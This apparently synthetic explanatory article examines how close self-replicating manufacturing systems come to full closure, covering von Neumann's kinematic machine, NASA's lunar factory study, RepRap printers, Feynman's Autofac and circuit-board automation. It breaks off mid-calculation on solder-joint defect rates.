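# How Close Automated Small-Scale Manufacturing Is to Running Without People

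## What it means for manufacturing to close the loop

In automated manufacturing, computer-controlled machines produce goods with little human labour. Examples include machine tools that cut metal from a digital drawing, robots that place components on circuit boards and printers that build metal parts from powder. People still load, adjust and repair these machines, and other industries supply their materials, spare parts and electricity. Since the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers have asked whether a set of machines could do without this help and build more sets like itself. NASA took up the idea in plans for a factory on the Moon. It now also comes up in discussions of self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep running and multiplying without people.

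Closure is the degree to which a production system can supply everything needed to build another copy of itself. It differs from automation, which refers to how few workers a factory needs per unit of output.

A factory can be highly automated and have almost no closure. In the 1970s, a study for Japan's trade ministry planned an "unmanned" metalworking plant. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, reports that a crew of ten was to run the plant around the clock in place of about 750 workers and make some 2,000 different parts. The planners also listed self-reproduction among their goals, but cutting the crew does not bring a plant closer to reproducing itself. If such a plant buys its bearings and computers, a second plant would have to buy them too, however few people work there.

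A factory could also close the loop while still relying on people to run it. Freitas and Merkle count a factory as self-replicating if it contains every tool needed to build another like it, even if people operate all of them. Their closest example is a company that sold small production plants in 12-metre shipping containers. Its $3.2 million assembly plant could make more than 700 kinds of these plants, including ones for making machine tools, ball bearings and electrical generators. They found no information on whether the assembly plant could make a second assembly plant, but thought it plausible. That seems optimistic, because none of the kinds they name makes electronics.

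A factory's degree of closure also depends on what it is supposed to make. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations and sent out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure in making automobiles. To copy itself, the complex would also have had to make its own presses, furnaces and 100 miles of internal railway.

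### Copying from ready-made parts

The mathematician John von Neumann first treated the problem rigorously in lectures in 1948 and 1949. In the 1949 lectures, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he imagined a machine floating in a large container among a practically unlimited supply of elementary parts, which it picks up and joins together. His editor, Burks, gives the clearest description of this "kinematic" machine in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969), listing switches and delays for the logic, girders for the frame, and elements that move, cut, weld and sense. The machine's memory is a zigzag tape of girders, on which a protruding girder stands for a one and a missing girder for a zero.

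The tape holds a complete description of the machine, which the machine follows as instructions. It senses which parts drift into contact with it, takes the ones it needs and assembles a second machine. Then it builds a new tape, copies the contents of its own tape onto it and attaches it to the second machine. The tape serves first as instructions and then as data to copy. This resolves the apparent paradox that a full description of the machine would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

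Von Neumann completed a detailed design only for a more abstract version on a grid of cells, but his work showed that self-copying involves no logical contradiction. It showed much less about manufacturing, because the parts in the container are already finished. He acknowledged that taking the parts as given threw "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also warned that choosing parts that are too large and capable defines the problem away. The scheme also left out fuel and energy and, as Taylor and Dorin note in *From Idea to Reality*, had no means of maintaining itself.

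A recent experiment shows how much the choice of parts matters. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Columbia University built a robot from five identical modules, each containing two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and docking magnets. A human operator decided where the robot went, using three commands (step forward, turn left, turn right), until it had picked up five spare modules. The spares then folded into a second robot of the same shape and broke away. The process worked once with this design and once with a three-module design. The robot made none of the modules, and the team has not yet tested whether a copy can make another copy.

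Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, offers a way to put a number on this. His "degree of self-replication" is the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of one input part:

degree of self-replication = system complexity ÷ part complexity

If complexity adds up across modules, the five-module robot scores 5. Chirikjian suggests scores in the tens or hundreds for artificial replicators so far, and perhaps millions for a bacterium, which builds itself from molecules such as amino acids. He adds that disorder matters, since picking parts from a neat array is easier than finding them scattered. Symmetry helps because there are fewer wrong ways to attach a symmetrical part. The Columbia modules have this advantage, since either end of one docks with either end of another.

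The supply chain behind the parts has several levels. A team at a 1980 NASA summer study proposed a series of milestones in a report that the National Space Society has republished as *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982). At the lowest level, a system copies itself from parts and subassemblies that someone supplies. It is harder for a system to copy itself from feedstock alone, the prepared material a machine consumes, such as metal powder or copper-clad board, and harder still to start from raw materials. Each move down the chain requires more machinery, which the system must also copy. Chirikjian regards this as the basic difficulty, because a more complex system can use simpler inputs but there is more of it to reproduce.

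### Matter, energy and information

The NASA team divided closure into three requirements. Matter closure means the system can process and shape matter in every way needed to build itself. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, to drive that construction. Information closure means it can command and control every process involved. A factory that makes all its own machinery but takes instructions from distant operators has matter closure without full information closure. A system can take in ore and sunlight and still be closed, as long as it gathers them itself.

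No known principle rules out full closure. The NASA team pointed to the industrial economy as a whole, which makes all the kinds of machines it uses. One objection is that the economy contains people, who have to reproduce too. Freitas and Merkle reply that a manufacturing economy which produces all of its own structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it. They answer the objection fairly for matter closure but concede it for labour. The example is also weak evidence about small systems, since the economy has millions of workers and a vast range of specialised plants. The NASA team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

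Each requirement has three further tests: whether the system can make all the kinds of parts, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough. Suppose a workshop can cut every kind of gear used in its own machines, so it passes the first test. If its cutting tools wear out after half the gears and it cannot replace them, it fails on quantity. If it can replace them but needs twelve years to make a full set of parts for machines that last ten, it fails on speed, and its capacity shrinks. Speed also determines the doubling time, which is how long a production system takes to double its own capacity.

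### When the parts list stops growing

Designing for closure is iterative. The designer lists every part in the system and checks whether the system can make it. If it cannot, the designer adds a machine, whose own parts may require more machines.

Whether the list ever stops depends on one number. Let *N* be the number of kinds of part in the first design, and let *r* be the average number of new kinds that the system must add in order to make each kind. The first round of additions brings *rN* new kinds, the next *r*²*N*, and so on:

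total kinds = *N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … = *N*/(1 − *r*), if *r* is below 1

If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the design never closes. If *r* is below 1, the design always closes, but its final size depends heavily on *r*. With *r* = 0.5, a first design with 1,000 kinds of part gains 500, then 250, then 125 and so on, and ends at 2,000 kinds. With *r* = 0.9, it gains 900, then 810, then 729 and so on, and ends at 10,000. After ten rounds of additions, the design with *r* = 0.5 is practically finished, while the one with *r* = 0.9 has about 6,900 kinds and more than 3,000 still to come.

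In a real design, *r* would vary between rounds. A lathe added to make one shaft can make many others, so later rounds should add fewer new kinds. The NASA team reports a related argument by two engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, that the list must end because all existing machines together contain a finite number of kinds of part, and making these takes a finite number of kinds of machine. This doesn't help a small workshop much, because the list might include most of modern industry before it ends.

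Designers can lower *r* by using the same screw, motor or bearing throughout, since repeated parts add nothing new to the list. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery considers such standardisation essential, because full closure covers both the parts and the tools that make them.

The other way to shorten the list is to buy some parts. Vitamin parts are those that a largely self-copying system cannot make for itself, such as chips or bearings. The name comes from nutrition, because humans reproduce themselves but have to consume vitamin C, which most other vertebrates can make. Buying a part also removes the need for the machines that would have made it, the machines that would have made those machines, and so on. In the formula, each kind removed from the first design shortens the final list by an average of 1/(1 − *r*) kinds, or ten kinds when *r* is 0.9. The reduction is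 probably far larger for a microchip.

This is why Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, call nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure. But they note that demand for vitamins grows as fast as the system does. If a 100-tonne system imports 4% of its mass as vitamins, its first copy needs 4 tonnes of them. After ten doublings there are 1,024 systems, and the next doubling needs 4,096 tonnes. In their model of lunar industry, computer chips become too expensive to launch from Earth within a few decades. On Earth transport is cheap, but whoever supplies the chips can still stop the growth. Chirikjian counts this as a safety advantage, because a replicator that needs outside parts cannot multiply unchecked.

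### What "90% closed" can mean

Most closure percentages in this field refer to mass, and they are easy to misread. One measure, the Tukey ratio, divides the mass of supplies from outside by the total mass of inputs needed for replication, so a fully closed system scores zero. The NASA team cites studies that found 90–96% closure within reach for manufacturing in space, with vitamins making up the rest. Those studies examined plants that made particular products, though, not plants that copied themselves. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimate that a small spacecraft could replicate 70% of its own mass using current and near-term technology. It would carry all its microchips and other microelectronics from Earth. Replication would stop when the chips ran out, even in a design with 96% closure.

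Counting kinds of part can give a very different figure than measuring by mass. Suppose a 500-kilogram milling machine has 100 kinds of part, and 20 of them, all heavy castings, plates and shafts, weigh 450 kilograms together. A workshop that makes only these 20 has reached 90% by mass but 20% by kinds. If it adds another 70 kinds, such as screws, brackets and covers, which weigh 40 kilograms together, it reaches 98% by mass and 90% by kinds. The last ten kinds, which include the bearings and the control electronics, weigh 10 kilograms together.

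Those last kilograms may account for most of the difficulty. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer named Friedman, who says it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, and they put the ratio of machine to product at roughly 35,000 to 1 by weight. Difficulty has no agreed unit, but Chirikjian suggests measuring it by the number of solid pieces in a part, the energy or number of operations needed to make it, or the length of the program that controls its production. Where inputs differ widely, he would compare the system with its most complicated input rather than the average. This is a sensible way to judge independence because a single missing part can stop a machine.

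The same pattern holds for raw materials. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain the elements in its own structure. For three estimates of that structure, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory were enough for more than 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a design with 18 elements and 2,984 kilograms for one with 84.

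### Hands and inputs

Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, repeats the old observation that a machine shop can make any part of itself, given steel, a machinist and enough time. The machinist and the steel are separate dependencies, and a single percentage for closure hides the difference between them. It is more useful to ask what work a production system still needs people to do and which inputs come from outside.

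The unit of manual labour is the intervention, which is any moment when a person must touch a machine or its material for production to continue. Loading, cleaning and repair all count. The mean time between interventions is the average time a machine runs before a person has to step in. Remote steering, like the Columbia operator's, is also human labour, but software could take it over without any change to the hardware. Inputs include vitamin parts, feedstock, power and the spare parts that keep existing machines running.

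Automating manual work can make it harder for a manufacturing system to produce all its own inputs. When a robot replaces the person who clears a jammed feeder, the system must also make or buy the robot's motors, gears, sensors and chips.

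## Machines designed to copy themselves: NASA's lunar factory, RepRap and the Autofac

Engineers have tried to design self-copying machines of very different sizes. In 1980 a team at a NASA summer study designed a 100-tonne factory that would copy itself on the Moon. RepRap, a British project that began in 2005, developed a desktop 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts. The Autofac, which the engineer Carl Feynman proposed online in 2024, would be a robotic metalworking shop in a one-metre cube. Of the three, only RepRap has produced working machines, and people assemble them by hand.

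### A factory for the Moon

The lunar factory began with a calculation about solar power. In 1979 a NASA working group estimated how long it would take to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon from a 100-tonne payload. Freitas and Merkle report that the group's answer was 6,000 years with ordinary machinery, but less than 20 with machinery that first copied itself. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, then pressed the 1980 summer study to look at full self-replication. Four participants worked out the designs, which appear in the study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982).

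The main design starts from a "seed" that lands, unpacks over one year and becomes a circular factory 120 metres across. Paving robots melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates the minerals and uses hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. A fabrication section casts parts in moulds and finishes them with lasers, and robots assemble the parts into more factory. The team estimated the mass and power of a seed that could make 100 tonnes of its own components per working year:

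| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Roof of solar cells | 22 | supplies the power |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

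The team used 1.7 megawatts as its working figure for power. Chemical processing takes at least 80% of the total at either end of the range, so the factory is mostly a refinery. The low estimate for fabrication, 137 kilograms, cannot include chip production, for which Freitas and Merkle give a separate figure of 7 tonnes and about 20 kilowatts. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had accepted chips as vitamin parts, but this team wanted the factory to make them.

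The team chose the 100-tonne mass and the one-year copying time rather than deriving them from the design. It chose the mass mainly because NASA could plausibly launch it and earlier studies had used similar figures. A much lighter seed would also have needed different machinery, because the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne. The team picked one year on similar grounds and sized the machines to match. It described the numbers as crude estimates and the design as a proof of principle.

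The design calls for no manual labor. The team allowed for remote control from Earth, so it aimed for a factory that would supply all its own materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily all its own information. It estimated that a complete description of the factory would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Writing the description is harder than storing it, because it has to cover every part and every step of assembly.

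### Why the last tenth of the material costs most

The team also calculated whether lunar soil could supply the right elements. The extraction ratio of an element is the mass of soil the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory:

*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ ÷ (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ)

Here *O*ₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I*ₙ is its share of the soil, and *E*ₙ is the fraction the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93 for every element. The plant can take all the elements from the same soil, so the ratio for the whole factory, *R*, equals the highest *R*ₙ.

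If the plant processes less soil than that, it runs short of some elements. Closure for each element is then the part of the need that the soil covers:

*C*ₙ = *O*ₙ if *R* is at least *R*ₙ, and *O*ₙ × *R*/*R*ₙ if it is less

Adding up *C*ₙ for all the elements gives the closure of the factory.

Suppose a machine is 60% iron, 39.9% aluminium and 0.1% copper. The team's figures for lunar soil are 13.2% iron, 6.8% aluminium and 14.4 parts per million of copper. A kilogram of the machine then requires 4.9 kilograms of soil for the iron, 6.3 for the aluminium and 75 for the gram of copper. The first 6.3 kilograms of soil give 99.9% closure. The remaining 0.1% takes another 68 kilograms, and the iron and aluminium in that soil are surplus.

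The team's results for three lists of elements follow the same pattern. The 18-element list came from the lunar design itself, after the team had removed as many exotic elements as it could. Full closure with this list needed an *R* of 45, or 45 tonnes of soil for each tonne of output. A list of 28 elements, based on the average non-fuel resources that Americans used in 1968, needed an *R* of 1,631. The 84-element list covered the materials that the United States consumed between 1972 and 1976, as if the whole country were one factory, and needed an *R* of 2,984. A seed making 100 tonnes a year would therefore have to process between 4,500 and nearly 300,000 tonnes of soil a year, depending on which materials its designers allowed.

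The first 90% took an *R* of at most 14 on every list, because common elements make up most of a factory's mass. Freitas and Zachary concluded that importing the last 5–10% may be cheaper. They advised designing a factory that must be fully independent around the elements abundant in its soil.

The calculation probably overstates how easily a factory could recover the rare elements. Recovering 93% of the copper from soil with 14 parts per million is much harder than recovering 93% of the iron. The calculation also covers only the supply of elements, and a factory can have all the elements in a ball bearing without being able to grind one. On Earth, ores concentrate the rare elements, so a factory would have to dig far less, but it would need deposits in many different places.

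### How fast the lunar factory could grow

The growth claim is the most striking part of the study. If every seed builds its own copy each year after the first year of unpacking, the number of units after *T* years is 2 to the power of *T* − 1, or 512 after ten years. The team thought growth could be faster if all the units worked together on one copy at a time. Two units would finish the next one in half a year, three in a third of a year, and so on:

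*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

For large *N* this sum is close to the natural logarithm of *N* plus 0.577. After ten years there would therefore be about 12,400 units, and if each made 100 tonnes a year, their combined output would be 1.2 million tonnes a year. The NASA report and the web draft by Freitas and Zachary both give the output as 100 × log₂ *N*, which would be less than 1,400 tonnes. This must be an error, because the team's own figures fit 100 × *N*.

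The sum also runs a year ahead. The team says that no copying happens in the first year, while the seed unpacks. If the 1 at the start stands for that year, the next term allows only half a year for the first copy, although a lone seed needs a full year to make one. The corrected formula is:

*T* = 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* − 1))

This gives about 4,550 units and 455,000 tonnes a year after ten working years. In the team's table, those ten working years take twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night.

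Perfect cooperation is also a strong assumption. Together, 4,550 units would have to complete a new 100-tonne factory about every two hours, using parts from thousands of sites. Two other participants in the study, Taneja and Walsh, argued that units on flat ground eventually enclose one another, after which growth is only quadratic. The team replied that rearranging the transport routes could keep the inner units supplied. The team's growth figures also don't account for machines wearing out.

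The copying time matters more than any of this. If each unit worked alone and took three working years to copy itself instead of one, there would be 8 units after ten years, not 512. The team assumed the one-year figure, so the growth claim shows what fast copying would produce but is not evidence that a unit could copy itself in a year.

The team proposed to start with its lowest milestone, a robot that assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts. The copy would then have to build another copy, which the team called the fertility test. NASA's next leaders did not fund the plan. More than forty years later, the modular robot at Columbia University has yet to pass the fertility test.

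### A lighter seed

Metzger and colleagues, who worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, proposed landing far less equipment. The first set would weigh 7.7 tonnes and include five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It could not copy itself, but it could make cruder machines from poor lunar alloys. These machines would weigh 2.5 times as much for the same job. They would then make somewhat better machines, and after six generations the industry would no longer need anything from Earth.

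In the meantime, operators on Earth control the robots, with a signal delay of about 2.5 seconds, and rockets bring the electronics. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises to 90% in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. Rockets land a total of 12 to 41 tonnes over about 20 years. Landing 12 tonnes leads to an industry of 156 tonnes with 60 robots, while landing 41 tonnes leads to one of as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots.

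Evolving towards closure is sensible because it avoids launching the heaviest machinery. But the team entered the percentages for electronics into a spreadsheet as targets, without deriving them from a design for a lunar chip plant, so the hardest step remains unexamined in the model.

The results also depend heavily on how fast the printers and assembly robots work. The main case assumes that each printer makes about half a kilogram of parts per hour, while commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At those lower rates, each generation might have to work for ten years instead of two, so the team proposes printing moulds and casting most of the parts. For assembly, the model allows four to eight weeks of robot labour per machine. If the robots take three times as long, the landed mass rises to about 83 tonnes, because Earth has to send more robots in the early generations. The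 operators could avoid these extra imports by accepting a slower schedule.

### RepRap: a printer that prints part of itself

RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper", is a family of 3D printers that melt a plastic filament and lay it down in thin layers. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project and made the designs free to use. The printer makes the brackets, joints and gears for a copy of itself. Its owner buys the motors, electronics, heated nozzle and most of the metal parts, then assembles and adjusts the new machine.

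The designers intended this division of labour and compared it to a partnership between species, in which people assemble and maintain the printers and receive useful objects in return. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years, which means the number doubled around every two and a half months, starting from a single machine.

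In 2008 the first RepRap model, Darwin, printed a full set of its own plastic parts. People built them into a second machine, which then printed one of its own parts. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, Ed Sells counted 48% of the second machine's parts as self-made, excluding fasteners. He thought a redesign could raise this to 67%, and that three new print heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer, could raise it to 94%. According to the RepRap website, the figure for the project's printers is 70%, and future versions will make their own circuitry, though not their chips.

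The RepRap version that went furthest toward printing its own parts is Snappy, which Garth Minette designed in 2014 and 2015. Hackaday's *The Most Self Replicating RepRap Yet* (2015) describes how he replaced most of the screws with plastic parts that snap together. He also replaced some of the belts and bearings with printed gears and toothed racks. The frame consists of small interlocking pieces because a printer cannot print a single piece as large as its own frame. According to 3D Printing Industry, Snappy is 73% printable and has 61 printed parts, which take about 150 hours to print.

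The 73% is a share of volume, which gives bulky plastic parts more weight. It leaves out the motors, the electronics, a glass plate, a bearing and the metal rods for vertical movement. Guinness World Records' *Most 3D-printed 3D printer* lists version 1.1c at 78% by number of pieces, or 86 of 110. Only 24 pieces remain, so a whole circuit board must count as one piece. If the board held 100 components and each counted separately, the share would drop to 41%.

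Both figures also leave out feedstock. A Snappy uses 2.4 kilograms of filament, which a chemical industry has to produce. The printer costs under $300 according to its RepRap page, and a later version, Snappy 3, costs about $216 according to its own page. These prices are low because other factories mass-produce the motors and electronics.

Neither percentage measures labour. Somebody has to assemble the printer, which takes only a couple of hours, and take finished parts off the plate, about once every two and a half hours if each of the 61 parts is printed separately. Printing several parts together means fewer interruptions, but a failed print then wastes more material. The 150 hours of printing come to less than a week, far below the doubling time of the early RepRaps, which suggests that growth depended mainly on how quickly people wanted new printers, bought the other parts and put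 them together.

### The Autofac: a machine shop in a box

Plastic is too weak for most machine parts, so other designers have started from metalworking. In 1980 William Bradley, a consultant at NASA, described a machine shop that could copy itself. He had visited a machinery company in Pennsylvania that maintained its own lathes, milling machines and presses, and he thought the site could nearly duplicate itself with human help. People would run his shop until computer-controlled manipulators replaced them. Bradley accepted that the manipulators' chips would have to come from outside. Like the NASA team, he judged closure by the parts list in his report, most of which Freitas and Merkle reproduce.

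Carl Feynman's Autofac is a small version of this shop with AI in charge. He described it in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The Autofac is a 50-kilogram box that holds a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a computer-controlled milling machine and lathe, a tool grinder and a heat-treating oven. Other devices grind ball bearings, wind motors, roll threads and sheet metal, and draw wire. The robot also has a press and a set of precision hand tools. To make a copy, the Autofac takes in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It first builds a new shed against its own wall, then fills it with machines.

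Feynman estimates the copying time from the labour of a human machinist. He takes the price of the tools in a machine shop, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages, which gives about one year of work. A professional machinist he asked thought this was about right. He then makes three adjustments. Tools at one-fifth scale finish their work five times as fast, because they move at the same speed over shorter distances. A machine that never rests works four times as many hours. A clumsy robot takes twice as long:

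1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

The last factor is the least certain. If the robot took ten times as long as a machinist instead of twice as long, a copy would take half a year. After one year there would be four Autofacs, compared with the thousand or so that Feynman expects.

His estimate of the inputs is even rougher. He puts them at 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and all the electronics. He bases these shares on the materials the US economy uses, not on a parts list for the Autofac. The 2% is the basis for his "starter pack" of vitamin parts, which weighs about a kilogram. Lubricant would add another 3.6 kilograms per copy. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic within three years, with their own windmills and steel mills. They would still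 need a billion starter packs, or about a million tonnes of parts from factories elsewhere.

Power is another large input. An Autofac draws 3 kilowatts continuously, and making each copy uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours. Feynman wants groups of Autofacs to share giant windmills because, he says, a windmill's output rises with the fifth power of its height. A reader pointed out that rotor area grows with the square of the height and wind speed increases only slightly, so the exponent is about 2.4. Doubling the height would then give roughly 5 times the output, not 32 times.

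The software would run mostly in a data centre. A model that processes both images and language would monitor the work and direct the robot, and conventional programs would do what such models did poorly in 2024. A calculator would do the arithmetic, planning software would track thousands of tasks, and manufacturing software would turn each drawing into tool movements. AI models have since become much better at arithmetic and planning, so physical handling is now the harder part.

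Problems the model could not solve would go to a person, and the answer would be sent to every Autofac so that people would have to solve each problem only once. For this to work, the rate of new problems per machine must fall at least as fast as the number of machines rises. Even if each of a billion Autofacs needed help only once a year, people would have to solve 2.7 million problems a day. Feynman admitted in the discussion that he could not prove the rate would fall fast enough and called it "a hope and only a hope".

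The most detailed objection came from a reader whose former employer had spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without help. But once or twice a shift, an operator had to use a screwdriver to replace worn cutting edges, then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size. Sometimes metal shavings tangled and somebody had to clear them every 15 minutes. Dirt on a part could cause a false measurement, and the resulting adjustment would spoil the next one or two parts. The company also bought driverless carts to move parts between machines, but they sat unused for ten years. Even so, the cells were more productive than manual work and made the company a lot of money.

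Feynman replied that a mobile pair of robot arms could do all these physical jobs, and that his developers would need to fix each software fault only once for all the machines. This is plausible for each job separately, but the reader's experience suggests that the difficulty lies in the number of jobs and in how often a small fault in one causes trouble in the next. He also described two robots that had failed because their badly routed wires flexed too much. An Autofac's designers would have to find and remove such faults from every machine in the box. He estimated that the whole task of making almost any metal part automatically, including the machine designs, the software and the AI for awkward handling, would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers.

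Other readers doubted the steel-based design. Modern workshops cut steel with carbide tools, which the Autofac cannot make. Feynman would return to an older method, cutting softer steel with hardened high-speed steel tools and resharpening them when they wear. One reader pointed out that high-speed steel contains uncommon metals, so this replaces one purchased input with another. The same reader argued that manufacturers use carbide and moulded plastic because they are cheaper, and that a workshop without them would struggle to compete with the ordinary economy. This is a strong objection to the Autofac as a business, but it matters less to anyone who values independence more than cost.

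Making metal parts would not be enough for the Autofac to copy itself. The reader with the machining experience said it would also need ways to make circuit boards and their components, chips, plastics, lubricants, heat-resistant furnace linings and anti-rust coatings. Even its wire-drawing machine needs a hard die that a lathe or milling machine can hardly make. Another reader thought a remote-controlled Autofac with purchased electronics had been technically possible for decades, though never competitive. He advised Feynman to begin with only one of three problems: making parts, assembling them or controlling the machines.

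## Making and assembling circuit boards

A printed circuit board (PCB) is a layered board of insulator and copper that holds and connects electronic components. RepRap printers and the Autofac both depend on purchased PCBs. A fabricator makes the bare board, and an assembler, usually at a different plant, solders components onto it. Large plants have automated most of both stages, and a small workshop can do simple versions of them.

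### Making the bare board

Fabrication starts with copper-clad laminate, a stiff sheet of woven glass cloth and epoxy resin with copper foil on its faces. Manufacturers call the ordinary grade FR-4. A simple board has copper on one or both sides. A multilayer board also has copper layers inside, and the fabricator makes these first.

The plant covers the copper of an inner layer with resist, a light-sensitive film, and exposes the film to ultraviolet light in the pattern of the circuit. The light hardens the film over the copper that will stay as wiring. A developer washes off the soft film, an etching bath dissolves the bare copper, and another bath strips the hardened film. The plant then stacks the inner layers with copper foil and sheets of prepreg, which is glass cloth in half-cured resin. A heated press bonds the stack into one panel.

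Next, drilling machines make holes wherever wiring on different layers has to connect. The wall of a fresh hole is mostly glass and resin, which do not conduct, so a chemical bath deposits a very thin film of copper on it. Electroplating then thickens the film. *Making a PCB*, a guide by the fabricator Eurocircuits, gives a final thickness of 25 micrometres. At the Eurocircuits plant, an operator loads the panels onto bars and checks every clamp, because the clamps carry the plating current.

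The outer layers are also imaged, but with the pattern reversed. The National Research Council's *Linkages* (2005) describes a sequence in which the hardened resist covers the copper that the plant will later remove. Plating adds copper and then a thin coat of tin to the exposed wiring. Once the resist is off, the tin protects the wiring while an etching bath dissolves the rest of the copper.

A layer of epoxy ink called the solder mask then covers everything except the pads where components will sit, to keep solder from bridging neighbouring lines. The pads receive a finish, such as solder or gold over nickel, that keeps the copper from oxidising. Finally, a test machine touches probes to the pads and checks the wiring for breaks and short circuits.

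### Adding the components

Assembly begins when a machine spreads solder paste, a mixture of powdered tin alloy and flux, through a steel stencil onto the board's pads. Pick-and-place machines then lift components from reels of tape with small vacuum nozzles and set them in the paste. A conveyor carries the board through a reflow oven, which melts the paste to form solder joints. JLCPCB, a large Chinese board maker, runs its ovens at about 240°C or 255°C, depending on the service.

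Cameras then check for missing, crooked or badly soldered parts, and X-rays check the solder joints hidden under chips. JLCPCB lists visual inspection separately from automated optical inspection, which suggests that people still look at the boards.

In a well-equipped plant, machines can do nearly every step alone once the material is in place. On a bench, somebody usually has to carry the board from one step to the next:

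| Step | Large plant | Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Unattended between panel loads | A person applies and exposes the film, or a mill makes it unnecessary |
| Etching | Unattended; staff monitor the bath | A person dips and rinses the board |
| Lamination | The press runs alone; people often build the stack | Rarely practical |
| Drilling | Unattended; the machine changes its own bits | A mill drills alone; a person may change bits |
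| Plating | Automatic line; people may clamp the panels | A person runs a small tank, or fits metal rivets instead |
| Solder mask and finish | Mostly unattended | A person applies them or leaves them out |
| Electrical test | Unattended after loading | A person with a meter |
| Solder paste | Unattended until the paste runs low | A person with a stencil, or a dispensing machine |
| Placement | Unattended until a reel runs out | Tweezers, or a small machine that a person loads |
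| Reflow | Unattended | A small oven runs alone for a few minutes |
| Optical inspection | Cameras; people check doubtful boards | A person with a magnifier |

### How few people a board plant needs

The best-known attempt to fabricate boards without production workers is probably the New Hampshire plant that Whelen Engineering, an American maker of warning lights, built in 2015. Whelen had previously bought its boards from China. According to Altium's *The eSmart Factory Comes to PCB Fabrication*, no human touches a panel, and a board goes from the end of drilling to its final finish in 108 minutes. The article reports a yield of 99.8% and a cost of half the Chinese price for large volumes and a tenth of it for prototypes.

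PCB007 Magazine notes that the continuous line starts only after drilling, so the 108 minutes exclude drilling and the steps before it. A plant with "no production workers" can still need a very small crew who understand it. In 2018 PCB007 Magazine reported that GreenSource, a spin-off from Whelen, had seven technicians monitoring its automated process and 17 staff in its whole multilayer plant.

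A newer American plant follows a similar pattern. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes equipment for power grids, runs a 91-metre plating line with two operators per shift, John Hendrickson of the company told PCB007 Magazine in 2025. The plant started with two-layer boards because complex ones would have magnified every problem in tuning the line. In 2025 most of its boards had four to six layers, and it planned to reach twelve by the end of that year. Tuning the line presumably depends largely on tacit knowledge, which workers gain from experience and no document records.

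Hendrickson also told PCB007 Magazine that the company automated to improve quality, not to cut staff. Handling damage is typically the most common defect in board shops, so fabricators have a reason to automate panel handling even where labour is cheap, and further progress seems likely.

### The work left over

In assembly, people step in most regularly to load components. Suppose a board has 100 components and an average reel holds 4,000. Each board uses one fortieth of a reel, so a line making 60 boards an hour needs a new reel about every 40 minutes. A workshop making ten boards a day would need one only every four days, but it would have to change many reels whenever it switched designs. Robots can fetch reels from a store, but threading the tape into a feeder is more delicate, and a person usually does it.

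Chemical baths need maintenance even when nothing breaks. Dissolved copper builds up in etching fluid, and plating baths lose the additives that keep the deposit even. Staff take samples, correct the mixture and eventually replace it. GreenSource automated part of this work by continuously regenerating its etching fluid and recovering the copper. Altium gives the Whelen plant's chemical recycling rate as 70%, but PCB007 Magazine reports that the plant's spending on chemicals fell by only 30%. Presumably, either recycling replaced the cheaper chemicals or the two figures measure different things.

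Some components do not suit a pick-and-place machine. Large capacitors and transformers may have long leads that must go through holes, and connectors must be pressed in the right direction. *Faster, smarter board-to-board connector locking*, from the robot maker ABB, describes the risk that a badly secured connector will come loose in use. Cables are harder for robots to handle because they bend.

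The least predictable work is finding and repairing faults. A board with 100 components might have 300 solder joints. If one joint in 10,000 is bad, the chance that a board has at least one bad joint is:

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

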